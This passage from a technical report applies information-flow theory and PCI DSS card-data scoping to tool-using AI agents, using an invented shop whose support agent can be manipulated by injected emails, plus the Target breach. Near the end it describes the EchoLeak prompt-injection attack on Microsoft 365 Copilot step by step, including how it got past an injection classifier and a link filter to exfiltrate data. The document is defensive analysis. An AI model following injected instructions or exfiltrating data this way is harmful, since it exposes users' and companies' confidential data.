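But it can still miss information that passes between processes. Denning splits Fenton's program into two processes. The first reads the secret `a` and, if it is false, sets `c` to true. The second then reads `c` and sets `b`. When `a` is true, the first process writes nothing, so `c` keeps its public label and reading it does not raise the second process's label. Two agents could leak information in the same way if one learned something from the other's failure to send a message.

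Some systems avoid the gap by fixing each process's level in advance. A process at level p may read only from places whose labels may flow to p, and write only to places p may flow to. Both explicit and implicit flows through the process then move upward. But the administrator has to choose p before knowing what the process will need, the inconvenience a rising label was meant to avoid.

### Label creep

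A label that can only rise tends to reach the highest level. Sabelfeld and Myers call this label creep, and judge that it makes dynamic labelling too restrictive for general use. After a process reads one secret file, everything it writes is labelled secret, including results that have nothing to do with the file. Other processes that read those results are then labelled secret too.

MITRE describes the same problem for integrity. Under its "low-water mark" policy, a process's trust level falls to that of the least trusted thing it has read. MITRE calls the result "rather disagreeable behavior" because a process that reads the wrong file can lose the right to modify things it needs for its work, and only restarting it restores that right.

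The shop's support agent would run into this almost at once. Suppose it starts out public and trusted, and the refund service accepts only trusted requests. A customer writes that a parcel arrived broken. The message is private and comes from outside, so reading it makes the agent secret and untrusted before it has looked up the order. The agent can no longer pay a refund, and it cannot reply if outgoing mail has to be public. Labels with owners and readers could allow the reply, since the customer may read about her own order, but the refund would remain blocked. Starting a fresh agent for each customer would keep one conversation from tainting the next, but would not help within a conversation.

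MITRE considers two other policies. Under strict integrity, the system refuses untrusted reads, so the process keeps its trust level. Recovery is easy, but a trusted support agent could not read its mail. Under the "ring" policy, a process may read anything, and the system checks only that it does not write to something more trusted than itself, so the process has to validate what it reads. An agent with a fixed list of tools and no restriction on its reading is in much the same position, because the validating is left to the model, which an injection can mislead.

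### Channels that labels do not cover

A proof of noninterference applies only to what it assumes an attacker can observe. Denning excludes signals such as a process's effect on the load of the machine, and Sabelfeld and Myers list several others:

- **Termination.** A program can loop forever if a secret is true and finish if it is false. The theorem of Volpano and colleagues compares only runs that finish.
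- **Timing.** A program can take longer for some secrets than for others. Giving both branches the same number of instructions may not be enough, because one branch may leave a value in the processor's cache that speeds up a later line.
- **Probability.** Suppose a program usually publishes a random four-digit number but occasionally publishes the real PIN. Every number is possible whatever the PIN is, but someone who runs the program often enough will see one number too frequently.
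- **Resources.** A program can fill a shared disk or memory, or change how much power the computer draws.

Randomness also complicates the definition. Volpano and colleagues point out that if a program assigns a random number to a public variable, two runs from exactly the same state can end differently, so the program fails their test without leaking anything. Language models often choose their output partly at random, so a useful definition for them would have to compare the probabilities of outputs instead of single outputs.

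### Why strict noninterference is rare

A more basic problem, which even perfect enforcement wouldn't solve, is that many useful programs are supposed to let some information through. A login check is the standard example. If the stored password changes while the guess stays the same, the public answer may change from "no" to "yes", so any working login check violates noninterference. Noninterference forbids even small leaks, such as the answer to a wrong guess at a four-digit PIN, which still leaves 9,999 possibilities.

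Myers and Liskov handle this with an explicit exception. In their password checker, the answer's label initially restricts who can see it, because the answer depends on the secret database. A marked line of code, running with the database owner's authority, then removes that restriction. The programmer has judged that one yes-or-no answer reveals little enough to release, although someone who could try every password would eventually find the right one. This authorised lowering of a confidentiality label is called declassification, and the corresponding step for integrity is called endorsement.

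The shop needs an exception for integrity because part of the support agent's job is to pay refunds in response to customer complaints, which are untrusted. Strict noninterference would prevent honest complaints, as well as fraudulent ones, from causing refunds.

Exceptions to the flow rules weaken the guarantees that researchers can prove. Volpano and colleagues considered a proposed `trust` operator that turns an untrusted value into a trusted one. They thought it would be useful in practice, but adding it to their language invalidated the soundness theorem, and they found it hard to say what the analysis would still guarantee. Smith, one of the three, later wrote that unsolved challenges had kept secure information-flow analysis from being used much in practice.

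## When an indirect connection counts

The shop's customer records and analytics server connect to the payment database only indirectly, through the login server. Whether they are in scope depends on how far scope spreads along a chain of connections.

The simplest rule, that anything connected to an in-scope system is itself in scope, would keep expanding the scope because it applies again to every system it adds. If the login server is in scope, so is the analytics server connected to it, and then so is every office computer that opens a sales report, including one that is on the internet. Gamey (2017), in *Understanding “Connected-to”*, reports hearing people argue in scoping debates that a business partner and customers on the internet must be in scope because a system connects to them.

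Counting only direct connections also fails. An attacker who had taken over the analytics server could go through the login server to reach card data, and a merchant could take any machine out of scope by putting another machine in front of it. The Council's exception for public networks keeps the internet out of scope, but it doesn't address chains of connections inside a company.

### Where the chain stops

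The 2017 guidance from the PCI Security Standards Council (PCI SSC) starts from the position that indirect access to the cardholder data environment (CDE) counts, however many systems lie in between. According to PCI SSC's *How does PCI DSS apply to individual PCs or workstations?* (2012), an assessor has to find out whether the systems that connect to the CDE "provide a path for other systems" into it.

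The next premise is that a connected-to system must not provide an access path between the CDE and an out-of-scope system. The analytics server may use the login server, as long as it cannot reach anything in the CDE through the login server.

Under the last premise, the system at the far end is out of scope only if an attacker with administrative access to it still could not affect the security of the CDE. Such an attacker can run any program on the machine, send any request it can send, and use any password they find there. The analytics system is therefore not out of scope merely because its software only ever requests sales figures.

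Together, these premises imply that scope extends from system to system until it reaches one whose controls would stop an attacker from going further. That system is in scope, but the systems beyond it are out of scope unless they connect by another route.

The rule assumes that the attacker controls the outer system, but not that they can take over the next one. If it assumed both, every attacker would reach the end of the chain. Instead, the merchant has to show what would stop the attacker. These controls must provide "reasonable assurance", which is less than certainty. PCI SSC's suggestions include a firewall on the in-scope machine itself, multi-factor authentication (a further proof of identity besides the password), administrator rights that work only from designated machines, and monitoring for suspicious behaviour.

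Gamey reasons about the internet in much the same way. Engineers design an online shop's server to deal with untrusted computers, so those computers don't matter to the assessment, even if someone calls them in scope. But a merchant has to verify the controls that keep its own office network out of scope, while the Council excludes the internet without any test.

### Shared services

PCI SSC applies the rule to a company whose office computers and card systems use the same login servers, time servers, backup tools and patch servers. These shared services connect to the CDE, so they are in scope. The difficulty is letting the office network use them without bringing that network into scope too.

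The company divides its network into three zones: the office network, the shared services and the CDE. The table lists ways an attacker on an office computer might try to reach card data, along with the example's controls against them.

| What the attacker tries | What stops it |
|---|---|
| Connecting straight to the CDE | Firewalls block every connection between the office network and the CDE |
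| Attacking a shared server through a service that office staff don't need | Firewalls open only designated ports on designated systems; an office computer can send a directory server nothing but authentication traffic |
| Logging in to a shared server as its administrator | Administrators can do this only from inside the shared-services zone, and the company logs and monitors it |
| Using an office account in the CDE | Accounts that work from the office network have no access to the CDE |
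| Going on from a captured shared server | Only designated servers can administer CDE systems, with multi-factor authentication, and the company monitors traffic between the two zones |

Once someone has tested these controls, the office network is out of scope, although its computers exchange messages with in-scope servers all day.

### The administrator's jump server

Suppose an administrator manages machines in all three zones from a workstation on the office network. The workstation needs access to the CDE, so it is in scope. The question is how to keep the other machines on that network out of scope.

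The company puts a jump server in the shared-services zone and makes it the workstation's only route into the CDE. Firewalls let designated staff connect to the jump server from that workstation and block everyone else. The administrator logs in to the jump server with an account that has no special rights there, and uses a different account to administer the CDE. Logging in also requires something independent of the workstation, such as a smart card, so a stolen password is not enough. Only someone sitting at the jump server can configure it, and monitoring software keeps card data from moving onto it from the CDE.

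An attacker who controlled the workstation could still wait for the administrator to log in and then misuse the session, which is a good reason for the workstation to be fully in scope. PCI SSC compares the workstation to a home computer that connects from outside, and it needs its own firewall because the surrounding network is untrusted. The office computers on either side of it are out of scope, because scope in this example depends on what a machine can reach rather than which network it is on.

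PCI SSC warns that neither example deals with an attacker who steals an administrator's account on the office network and uses it to enter the CDE. It recommends limiting each account to the systems or network segments where its owner has an assigned role. Otherwise, the stolen password may still work inside the CDE even if a firewall blocks the attacker's machine.

### Permission and authority

In access control research, Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* distinguishes a program's permissions from its authority. Permissions cover what the program may do to objects it can access directly, while authority covers all the effects it may cause, whether directly or through permitted interactions with other programs.

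In their example, Alice may read a password file and Bob may not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read the file even though he lacks permission, and nobody has broken a rule of the system. Bob's authority comes partly from the permissions, which let Alice read the file and communicate with Bob, and partly from what Alice chooses to do.

An analyst can therefore work out a limit on Bob's authority in two ways. The first is to follow every path that the permissions allow and assume that each program along the way passes on whatever it can. This shows either that Bob cannot reach something or that he might. The second is to also consider how some of the programs behave, which can rule out access that the first method left possible. For example, if Alice is a program that only ever answers whether a password is correct, Bob cannot use her to read the file.

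Miller and Shapiro criticise thirty years of formal security research for relying on the arrangement alone. Researchers treated every program as hostile, and so "proved" that certain systems could not enforce policies that programmers were already enforcing on them with small, trustworthy programs. Miller (2006) defined permission and authority informally in *Robust Composition*, and Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016) later proposed formal definitions in *Permission and Authority Revisited*.

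A merchant that follows every connection considers only how the systems are connected. The stopping rule also considers how the system in the middle behaves, so it depends on somebody having examined that system.

### The shop before the agent

The two approaches produce different results for the online shop. Following every connection means starting a list with the payment database and repeatedly adding any component with an arrow to one already on the list. The finished list is called the transitive closure.

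| Step | Components added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Payment database | 1 |
| 1 | Refund service, login server | 3 |
| 2 | Customer records, analytics server | 5 |
| 3 | None | 5 |

Five of the seven components are in scope. The mailbox and the web fetcher are excluded because they have no arrows to the others before the agent is added.

Under the stopping rule, a component is in scope if it

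- belongs to the CDE or has an arrow into it, or
- has an arrow to an in-scope component, and the shop has not verified that this component blocks the way onward.

The refund service and the login server connect directly to the database, so they stay in scope whatever controls they have. But if the shop verifies the controls on the login server, the customer records and the analytics server are no longer in scope, which leaves three of the seven components. The analytics server can reach the database through the login server, either directly or by going through the customer records first, so controls on the login server can close both routes.

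The shop has to close both, though. If it blocked the analytics server's direct route but did nothing about the customer records, the records would still be in scope, and so would the analytics server, because it can send them requests. The total would be five again.

Going by the shared-services example, the shop would have to show that a firewall lets the two outer systems send the login server only sign-in requests. It would also have to show that nobody can administer the login server from either system, and that the accounts used on them have no rights in the payment database or the refund service. An attacker on the analytics server could still try passwords and read the replies, but a successful sign-in with one of those accounts would not lead to card data.

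A firewall is not enough by itself, because attackers can also use permitted traffic. If the login server copied its list of payment staff from the customer records, an attacker with control of those records could add a name to the list and sign in as that person. So the shop also has to check what the login server does with the data it receives.

### Effects that must pass through an intermediary

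Under the shop's policy, the analytics server may affect the login server, and the login server may affect the payment database, but the analytics server may affect the database only through the login server. Ordinary noninterference cannot express this policy.

The notation u ⇝ v means that u may affect v directly. The policy has the form A ⇝ B and B ⇝ C, but not A ⇝ C. Under the ordinary definition, leaving out A ⇝ C means that C must see exactly what it would have seen if A had never acted. That rules out A's effects through B as well as its direct ones. B could still receive from A and send to C, but only if isolated halves of B handled the two tasks. Adding A ⇝ C would allow too much, because A could then affect C without going through B.

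Rushby (1992) gives a definition that fits in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, and credits the main idea to Haigh and Young. The test for what Rushby calls intransitive noninterference deletes only those of A's actions that B had no later chance to pass on, whereas the ordinary test deletes them all.

In detail, let α be a sequence of actions and u the observer. Start with a set S that contains only u, and go through α from the last action to the first. If the component that performed an action may directly affect some member of S, keep the action and add that component to S. Otherwise, delete the action. What remains is called ipurge(α, u). If out(α, b) is the output of a further action b after the system has run α, the system is secure when

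out(α, b) = out(ipurge(α, u), b) for every α, every u and every action b by u.

The ordinary definition is the same except that S never grows beyond u itself. Rushby proves that the two definitions agree whenever ⇝ is transitive, as it is in Denning's lattices.

Pinsky's *Absorbing Covers and Intransitive Non-Interference* gives a simple example in which a user may print a file only after a program called the labeler has marked it, so the policy is user ⇝ labeler ⇝ printer. The user can read and write, and the printer is the observer.

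| Actions, in order | Left by the ordinary test | Left by the intransitive test |
|---|---|---|
| Read, write, read | Nothing | Nothing |
| Read, write, label, write | Label | Read, write, label |

In the first sequence the labeler never runs, so neither definition allows anything the user did to affect the printer. In the second, the labeler could have relayed information about the first read and write, so the intransitive test keeps them. It deletes the final write, which came too late for the labeler to relay. A printer whose output depended on that write would be insecure.

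Rushby shows that a system that reliably controls reading and writing can enforce this just by preventing C from reading any storage location that A can write to. The firewalls between the office network and the CDE restrict network connections in a similar way.

But the definition doesn't restrict what the intermediary does. A login server that forwarded every command from the analytics server to the database would satisfy it. In Rushby's example, a device sends the body of each message through an encryption unit and the header through a bypass, because network switches need to read the header. A bypass that sent out whole messages unencrypted would also satisfy the definition. Rushby notes that specifying what the intermediaries must do is a "separate problem".

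The card standard's controls exist largely to address that problem. Blocking direct connections forces an attacker on the analytics server to go through the login server, where other controls are supposed to prevent harm by that route. In this respect the card rule is closer to ordinary noninterference, because it also forbids indirect effects. But it is narrower, covering only the security of card data, and it relies on an assessor's examination instead of a proof.

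Researchers have also questioned whether the definition is strict enough. Van der Meyden (2007) compares five definitions in *A comparison of semantic models for intransitive noninterference* and finds Haigh and Young's the weakest. Suppose two systems each affect C through their own separate intermediary. Under Rushby's version, C may learn which of the two acted first, although neither intermediary could know this. Van der Meyden's alternatives rule this out by letting a component pass on only what the policy allows it to know.

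### The Target breach

In late 2013, thieves used a supplier's credentials to enter the network of Target, a large US retailer, and steal card data. The Senate Commerce Committee staff report *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the attack from press coverage and expert analyses.

The supplier was Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor in Pennsylvania with remote access to Target's network for billing, contracts and project management. At least two months before the theft began, attackers sent Fazio infected emails and stole its credentials, which probably gave access to Target's external billing system. They entered Target's network on 12 November. By 30 November they had installed malware on most of its payment terminals. The malware copied card data from memory before the terminals sent the data for processing. From 2 December, the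 attackers moved 11 gigabytes of data out through other Target servers they had compromised, over about two weeks.

When the report came out, it was still unclear how the attackers had got from the billing system to the terminals. A former member of Target's security team thought the supplier portal was probably not fully isolated from the rest of the network. Outside analysts suspected that the attackers had used a default account belonging to management software.

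The thieves took details of about 40 million credit and debit cards, along with names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses for up to 70 million customers (Weiss and Miller, *The Target Data Breach*, 2014). Target had obtained PCI DSS certification in September, about two months before the attackers got in. In a later filing, the company said that an independent assessor had found "the portion of our network that handles payment card information" to be compliant.

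The Target breach is a good argument for counting indirect access. The billing system was not part of the payment system, so a scope limited to the machines that handle cards would have left it out. Under the stopping rule, it could be out of scope only if someone who controlled it could not reach card data, and the attackers apparently did reach card data from it. If Target and its assessor put the billing system out of scope, they were wrong by the standard's current test.

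The classification could have mattered in practice. The version of PCI DSS then in force required two-factor authentication for remote access to payment networks, and a former manager told the journalist Brian Krebs that Target rarely asked minor contractors for it. A second factor might have made Fazio's stolen password useless. Target's failures went beyond scoping. Its security software raised urgent alerts each time the attackers installed the program for moving data out, but the Senate Commerce Committee staff found that the security team had not reacted.

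The breach also shows how the rule can fail in practice. The rule gives the right answer about the billing system only if the person applying it already knows that a route to the terminals exists. PCI SSC later wrote that many merchants had learned only after a breach that their segmentation did not work.

### How much is left to judgement

One might object that a boundary based on "reasonable assurance" is wherever an assessor is willing to put it, and the PCI Security Standards Council more or less concedes that there is no formula. Its *What is meant by "adequate network segmentation" in the PCI DSS?* calls the adequacy of a particular arrangement "highly variable" and dependent on the network's configuration, the technologies in use and any other controls. The shared-services example comes with a warning that another company may need more controls or fewer.

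People disagree about what is in scope. Gamey describes someone who argued that systems at a second site were out of scope because they were on a different network segment, even though no firewall separated the two. Someone else argued that the system holding a payment application's source code could not affect security.

Gamey's own approach is to count every connected system as in scope and then decide that no requirements apply to some of them. These might include a business partner's computer that downloads reports with shortened card numbers. This avoids some arguments and keeps the connection on record. But somebody still has to judge whether the connection is harmless when deciding which requirements apply.

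The transitive closure needs much less judgement, since anyone with an accurate map of the connections would get the same answer. However, it includes systems that couldn't do any harm. The shop would have to assess five components instead of three. A larger company might have to assess nearly everything, and people would have little reason to build separations that didn't change the result.

The stopping rule leaves room for judgement only about what an attacker with full control of the outer system could do, and the merchant still bears the burden of proof. If two assessors disagree about the login server, they are disagreeing about whether a particular attack would work, and a tester can try it. A successful attack settles the disagreement, but a failed attempt is less conclusive.

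A proof could in principle replace some of this judgement. Rushby had a computer check his main theorem, but the theorem applies only to systems that meet its assumptions. Someone would also still have to specify what the intermediary may do, and how hard that is depends on the intermediary. A server that accepts sign-in requests in one fixed format has few behaviours to examine. If it also ran whatever scripts other systems sent it, an assessor might never reach a definite answer.

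## Where a tool-using agent falls under the card rules

A support agent is hard to assess as an intermediary because it acts on ordinary language, and nobody can list everything a customer's email might lead it to do. Revilla points out in *PCI DSS and the AI Agent Era* that the standard contains nothing about agents and that its access rules assume either human users or service accounts, which ordinary programs use. An agent doesn't fit either description well.

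The general definitions still cover a tool-using agent. The copy of the standard on WithPCI counts purchased, subscribed and custom-built software as system components, so a shop cannot keep an agent out of scope by renting it from another company. The assessor asks the same questions about the agent as about any other component.

### The Council's AI principles

PCI SSC has published principles for AI systems in payment environments. The only "must" is that organisations deploy and manage AI systems in compliance with whichever PCI requirements apply. The other principles, worded as "should", "should not" or "may", are advice. The Council acknowledges that people cannot always inspect how an AI system works, but does not accept this as a reason for failing to meet a requirement.

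Several of them limit what an agent can touch. The Council starts from Requirement 7 of the standard, which calls for least privilege (only the powers a job needs) and need to know (only the data it needs). An AI system should also have its own credentials, which staff can track and revoke. Ideally, these work only from that system, so a thief cannot use them elsewhere. The system should not hold cryptographic keys or other users' passwords. The Council also recommends isolating AI systems but does not require a segmented network. For the online shop, separate credentials mean giving the support agent its own account on the refund service instead of the login of whoever installed it. If the shop suspected a prompt injection, it could then cut off the agent without locking out an employee.

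Other principles deal with responsibility. One person should answer for what the system does, and the logs should, where possible, record the input and reasoning behind each output. An AI system should not give management-level approvals, because it cannot accept responsibility for them, but it may advise on a decision and carry it out afterwards. For software patches, the Council would accept anything from blanket approval to approval for each machine, depending on a risk analysis. A shop manager could presumably give blanket approval for refunds below a certain amount.

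The Council also advises organisations to treat an AI system as a potential "malicious insider" when they analyse threats and rehearse their response to incidents. An insider already has a password and a place on the network, so a firewall at the edge doesn't stop them. Treating the system this way is close to scoping's assumption that an attacker already controls it, and means the shop doesn't need to estimate how often injections succeed. But the Council recommends it for planning and doesn't connect it to decisions about scope.

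### The 2026 supplement

The Council has since added a longer information supplement, *Security Considerations for AI Systems*. Malone describes it as covering the use of AI in payment environments and the defence of traditional systems against attackers who use AI. IT Business Net's *PCI SSC Publishes Additional Guidance on Securing AI in Payment Environments* (2026), a reprint of the Council's press release, states that the guidance is not mandatory and that the standard takes precedence wherever the two differ. The supplement includes a diagram on scoping AI systems, but whether an agent is in scope still depends on version 4.0.1 of the standard.

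Pogorelec (2026), in *PCI SSC calls for human approval of AI agent actions*, reports that the Council extends least privilege to "least agency", which limits an AI system's capabilities, as well as its access, to what its tasks need. The Council recommends enforcing these limits with independent controls, such as network isolation. An instruction to the model would not count as independent, since an injection could override it. The Council also recommends that organisations keep an inventory of their AI systems and what each one connects to. Without it, a merchant would struggle to map the data flows of an agent that an employee had set up without telling anyone.

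The recommendation that bears most directly on reach is to avoid combining three things in one AI system: access to sensitive data, communication with the outside world, and unrestricted input from untrusted sources. The shop's agent has all three, because it reads customer records, sends email, and takes in messages and web pages from strangers. Together they let an attacker give the agent instructions and have it send back stolen data. An attacker who wants a fraudulent refund doesn't need the agent to send email, so blocking outgoing email would make the customer records safer but leave refunds just as exposed.

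Where a workflow needs all three, the Council recommends dividing it among agents with different permissions. That may achieve little if the agents can write freely to each other. Suppose one agent reads the shop's email and writes summaries, and a second reads the summaries and requests refunds from the refund service. An attacker's email can then influence a refund through the summary. The shop now has nine components, and following every connection puts all nine in scope. The division helps much more if the first agent can pass on only an order number and a complaint chosen from a short list.

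Under the supplement, a person can approve each task, or the AI system can perform authorised actions under monitoring. In the second case, the organisation should define which actions are permitted, which of those need approval, what triggers a shutdown and how to reverse a change. But if an agent has access to unencrypted card data, the Council calls for a person to explicitly approve any action involving that data. Revilla, writing before the supplement came out, wants a person to confirm every action that creates, changes or deletes data in a production system, whether or not it involves a card. Under that rule, someone at the shop would have to confirm every refund.

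The principles leave open whether a mailbox is in scope merely because an agent reads its messages, which is the question that matters most for the shop's scope.

### The shop with the agent

With the agent installed, the list of components that can influence the payment database grows to include the whole shop.

| Step | Components added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Payment database | 1 |
| 1 | Refund service, login server | 3 |
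| 2 | Customer records, analytics server, support agent | 6 |
| 3 | Mailbox, web fetcher | 8 |

Before the agent was added, the mailbox and the web fetcher had no route to the payment database. Now a stranger's email or a web page can lead the agent to call the refund service, which sends a request to the database. The customer records gain a second route, because a customer can type instructions for the agent into the delivery notes, which it reads when it looks up the order. An attacker who controlled the analytics server might also be able to plant text in the customer records, since that server can send requests to them.

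The change is larger under the stopping rule, which ends scope at a system the shop has verified would block an attacker. Three of the shop's seven components had been in scope, because controls on the login server cut off the customer records and the analytics server. The login server and its firewall have not changed and those controls still work, but the route through the agent bypasses them. All eight components are now in scope until the shop verifies a block somewhere on the new route.

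Revilla argues that the chat services staff use to give agents orders matter when deciding scope if those orders lead to actions in a payment environment. A shop's mailbox becomes the same kind of channel if an agent can mistake a customer's message for an order, so what people write in their emails can be a reason to put the mailbox in scope.

### The context as a flat network

The agent brings the whole shop under the card rules for much the same reason that a single machine with card data brings in everything else on a flat network. Any passage in the agent's context, including the courier's web page, can affect a refund request, and experiments by Ye and colleagues suggest that role tags are a poor substitute for a firewall.

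The comparison has a limit, because a network connection gives an attacker less than a way into an agent's context does. An attacker who controls an office computer and can send packets to a server still needs a software flaw, a careless setting or a stolen password to take over the server. The owner can patch the flaw or change the password. With an agent, ordinary content may be enough. Suppose an attacker's email says that a parcel arrived broken and that a manager has already agreed to a refund. The mail server handles the email correctly, and security tools have no malformed packet to detect. If the agent acts on the email, the attacker gets a refund without breaking any of the software.

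Current models resist most prompt injections, so an injection is less likely to succeed than a packet is to reach its destination on a flat network. An assessor still could not give the shop much credit for the model's resistance, because a merchant cannot exclude a system from scope just because an attack on it would probably fail.

A merchant can divide a flat network with a firewall, but also has no comparable way to divide a single context. It has to use several contexts and restrict the messages between them, or limit what the systems around the agent will do at the agent's request.

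### Narrowing the refund service

Suppose the shop takes the second option and rewrites the refund service. The agent can now send it only an order number. The service refunds only the card used for the order and never pays more than a fixed cap. Its only reply is whether it paid or refused the refund, so the agent receives no card data from it.

Suppose an attacker has complete control of the agent. They can submit any order number, as often as the service allows, and may learn which order numbers exist, but this is not card data. They cannot name another card, request a card number or send their own commands to the payment database. So if the service works as designed, even a hostile agent cannot affect the security of the cards. An attacker who controls the mailbox, the web fetcher or the customer records can do no more through the agent, because at most they could take it over.

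That is the case for putting four of the eight components in scope: the payment database, the refund service, the login server and the agent. It depends on several things that the shop would have to verify:

- The refund service rejects anything that is not an order number. Revilla recommends this kind of check for any tool that a model can call, because from a security standpoint the model is an untrusted source of input.
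- The agent's machine can send the refund service refund requests and nothing else, so an attacker cannot use it to log in to the service as an administrator.
- The agent's credentials do not work on the login server or the payment database.
- The login server still blocks the older routes from the customer records and the analytics server.
- The agent runs on a machine of its own. The most common arrangement Revilla has seen, and the most dangerous, is an agent on an employee's workstation, with the employee's keys loaded and a connection open to internal networks. In the shop, such an agent might be able to contact the payment database directly, however narrow the refund service was.

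The model's resistance to injection is not on the list because, if the listed conditions hold, the result would be the same even if every injection succeeded.

The agent counts as connected-to because every refund it requests leads to a request to the payment database, and the Council includes systems that can access the CDE through another system, even over a restricted connection. A strict application of the stopping rule would exclude the agent and narrow the scope further, to three components, because the block is in the refund service, between the agent and the CDE. The analytics server's case is different because its sign-in requests need go no further than the login server.

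An assessor could fairly object that the same reasoning brings the mailbox back into scope, since an email can cause a refund request and therefore a request to the database. The mailbox cannot call the refund service itself, but the text it supplies may be enough to cause the call. A better reason to exclude the mailbox is that nothing sent along this route could harm card data, but that is equally true of requests from the agent. The choice between three and four therefore depends on how literally one reads the words about access through another system.

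Four is defensible and the more sensible choice. The argument relies on the agent having only one narrow route to the card systems, but a developer could add another tool in an afternoon. If the agent is in scope, somebody has to look at it regularly and might notice the change.

### If the service returns a card number

Suppose a developer changes the refund service so that its reply includes the full card number, perhaps to let the agent tell customers which card to check. The refund service and the agent then both process card data, so both become part of the CDE. The mailbox, the web fetcher and the customer records all connect directly to the agent, which is now in the CDE, so they are in scope whatever controls they have.

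| Component | Agent added, nothing verified | Refund service narrowed | Full card number returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment database | CDE | CDE | CDE |
| Refund service | In scope | In scope | CDE |
| Support agent | In scope | In scope | CDE |
| Login server | In scope | In scope | In scope |
| Customer records | In scope | Out of scope | In scope |
| Mailbox | In scope | Out of scope | In scope; CDE if the agent emails the number |
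| Web fetcher | In scope | Out of scope | In scope |
| Analytics server | In scope | Out of scope | In scope unless the customer records block it |
| Total in scope | 8 | 4 | 7 or 8 |

To keep the analytics server out of scope, the shop would have to show that nobody could use it to plant text in the customer records for the agent to read.

The card number also leaves the shop if another company runs the model, because that company receives the whole context at every later step. Revilla classifies model providers as third-party service providers under the standard because they receive the prompts, and suggests considering a self-hosted model for the most sensitive uses. The model would then be inside the shop's own CDE.

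Fetching web pages gives an attacker another way to get the card number out. To fetch a page, the agent has to send out the page's address, and a hijacked agent could put the card number in the address of a page on the attacker's site. Revilla's claim that an agent that can only read cannot leak data, even after a successful injection, is therefore too optimistic for an agent that reads the web.

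The PCI SSC's call for human approval would apply here, but it would be awkward to follow because, while the card number is still in the agent's context, it is hard to tell which later actions don't involve it. It is easier to keep the number away from the agent. The PCI SSC suggests using truncated card numbers, or payment tokens that stand in for the real number, to limit an AI system's effect on scope. The last four digits would be enough to tell a customer which card to check.

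### Objections to borrowing the rule

Nobody appears to have proposed card scoping as a general rule for agents, including those that have nothing to do with payments. The Council and Revilla apply the card rules to AI in payment environments, where merchants already have to follow them. The comparison between a context and a flat network, and the wider use of the stopping rule to limit an agent's reach, are this report's own. There are two serious objections to them.

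Scope assigns duties of protection but does not grant or deny permissions. When an assessor puts the agent in scope, the shop has to secure, monitor and document it, but the agent can still do everything it could do before. The shop could accept that all eight components were in scope, protect each of them well, and still have an agent that pays refunds because it follows instructions in a stranger's email.

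The objection holds for systems that are in scope. Requirement 7 obliges the shop to give them the least privilege their jobs need, but the shop decides what the jobs are. If it decides that the agent's job is to pay refunds of any size, the agent needs that power. The objection is weaker when the shop takes a system out of scope. To exclude the mailbox, the shop had to rewrite the refund service, which took powers away from the agent. The part worth borrowing is therefore the test for exclusion, which is based on what an attacker with full control of a system could do. Someone designing an agent can keep removing powers until that is acceptable.

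The other objection is that the standard protects card data, and a fraudulent refund can leave that data safe. Suppose a customer receives an undamaged parcel, keeps it and writes an email that tricks the agent into refunding her. The shop loses money, but the refund goes to the card that paid, the amount is below the cap, and no card number leaves the database. Even if the shop removed the cap, it would still have four components in scope. PCI SSC makes the same distinction when it suggests limits on how much an AI system can spend with a token or single-use card number, and notes that such limits are beyond the scope of PCI requirements.

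The definition of scope in 4.0.1 depends on the security of card data, and a wrongly approved payment need not expose any. People who write about AI in payments often treat the two kinds of harm together. Polygraf AI's *PCI-DSS and AI Tools*, a vendor's guide to deciding whether an AI system is in scope, lists payment approval among the decisions that affect the security of the CDE. Laudermilk's *Including AI Within Your Targeted Risk Analysis* warns that attackers could exploit agents to expose card numbers or to accept transactions. Even the Council's principles advise protecting AI systems against attacks aimed at fraudulent payments.

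According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the card technology body EMVCo is separately developing a way for the parties to a card payment to find out what a consumer authorised an agent to do. This should help with agents that shop for people, but it is less obviously useful for a merchant's own agent, which pays refunds on the merchant's authority.

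The shop can meet the objection by testing whether an attacker could cause a refund that the shop does not owe, rather than whether an attacker could affect card data. Under this test, narrowing the refund service no longer excludes any components, so all eight count again. Anyone who controls the mailbox, the web fetcher or the customer records can still try to get the agent to issue such a refund, and the analytics server can reach the agent through the customer records.

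The card standard does not let a merchant skip a requirement because the risk is small, but with refunds the shop can decide how much it is willing to lose. The per-refund cap helps limit that loss, but it is not enough by itself. If the cap is $50 and an attacker gets the agent to submit 2,000 valid order numbers, the shop loses up to $100,000. If the refund service also refuses to pay out more than $1,000 a day at the agent's request, an attacker who controls the agent can cost the shop at most $1,000 a day in refunds. A tester could check that limit, but the shop has to choose the figure.

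## Prompt-injection incidents judged by both methods

The online shop is an invented example, with connections kept simple for the argument. Four real incidents from 2025 and 2026 are a harder test of both methods. In three of them, security researchers planted text that steered a real AI assistant. In the other, thieves used credentials that an AI product held, without needing to mislead its model.

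The two questions for each incident are whether card-style scoping would have put the source system in scope beforehand, and whether label tracking would have blocked the final action. None of the attacks targeted card numbers, so the data at risk takes their place. The source system is where the attacker's text or access came in. In an email attack, this is the victim's mailbox, because the exception for the internet excludes the attacker's own computer. The label-tracking judgements assume a coarse-grained tracker, with one label for the model's whole context. All the answers are judgements in hindsight, and it is much easier to map the right connections after an attack has revealed the route.

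### An email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and messages. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email from an outsider could make it leak internal data, a flaw they named EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, trace the path from published accounts, without having rerun the attack:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email that reads like an ordinary business request.
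2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents.
3. Following the email, the model writes internal data into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's software loads the image automatically, which sends the address, and the data in it, out of the company.

The attack got past three safeguards. A prompt-injection classifier classified the email as normal correspondence. A filter that removed outside links missed links written in an alternative format. The employee's software loaded images only from approved addresses, but these included a Microsoft Teams service that fetches content from other sites on request, so the service passed the data on.

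EchoLeak put any data in Copilot's context at risk, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, but it was a demonstration. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the details came out, and said it had no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a later Copilot flaw, SearchLeak, which exposed mail and files after one click on a link. Microsoft has fixed that flaw too.

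Aim called EchoLeak an "LLM scope violation", meaning that an outsider's text led the model to cross a trust boundary and leak internal data. PCI DSS uses "scope" in a different sense.

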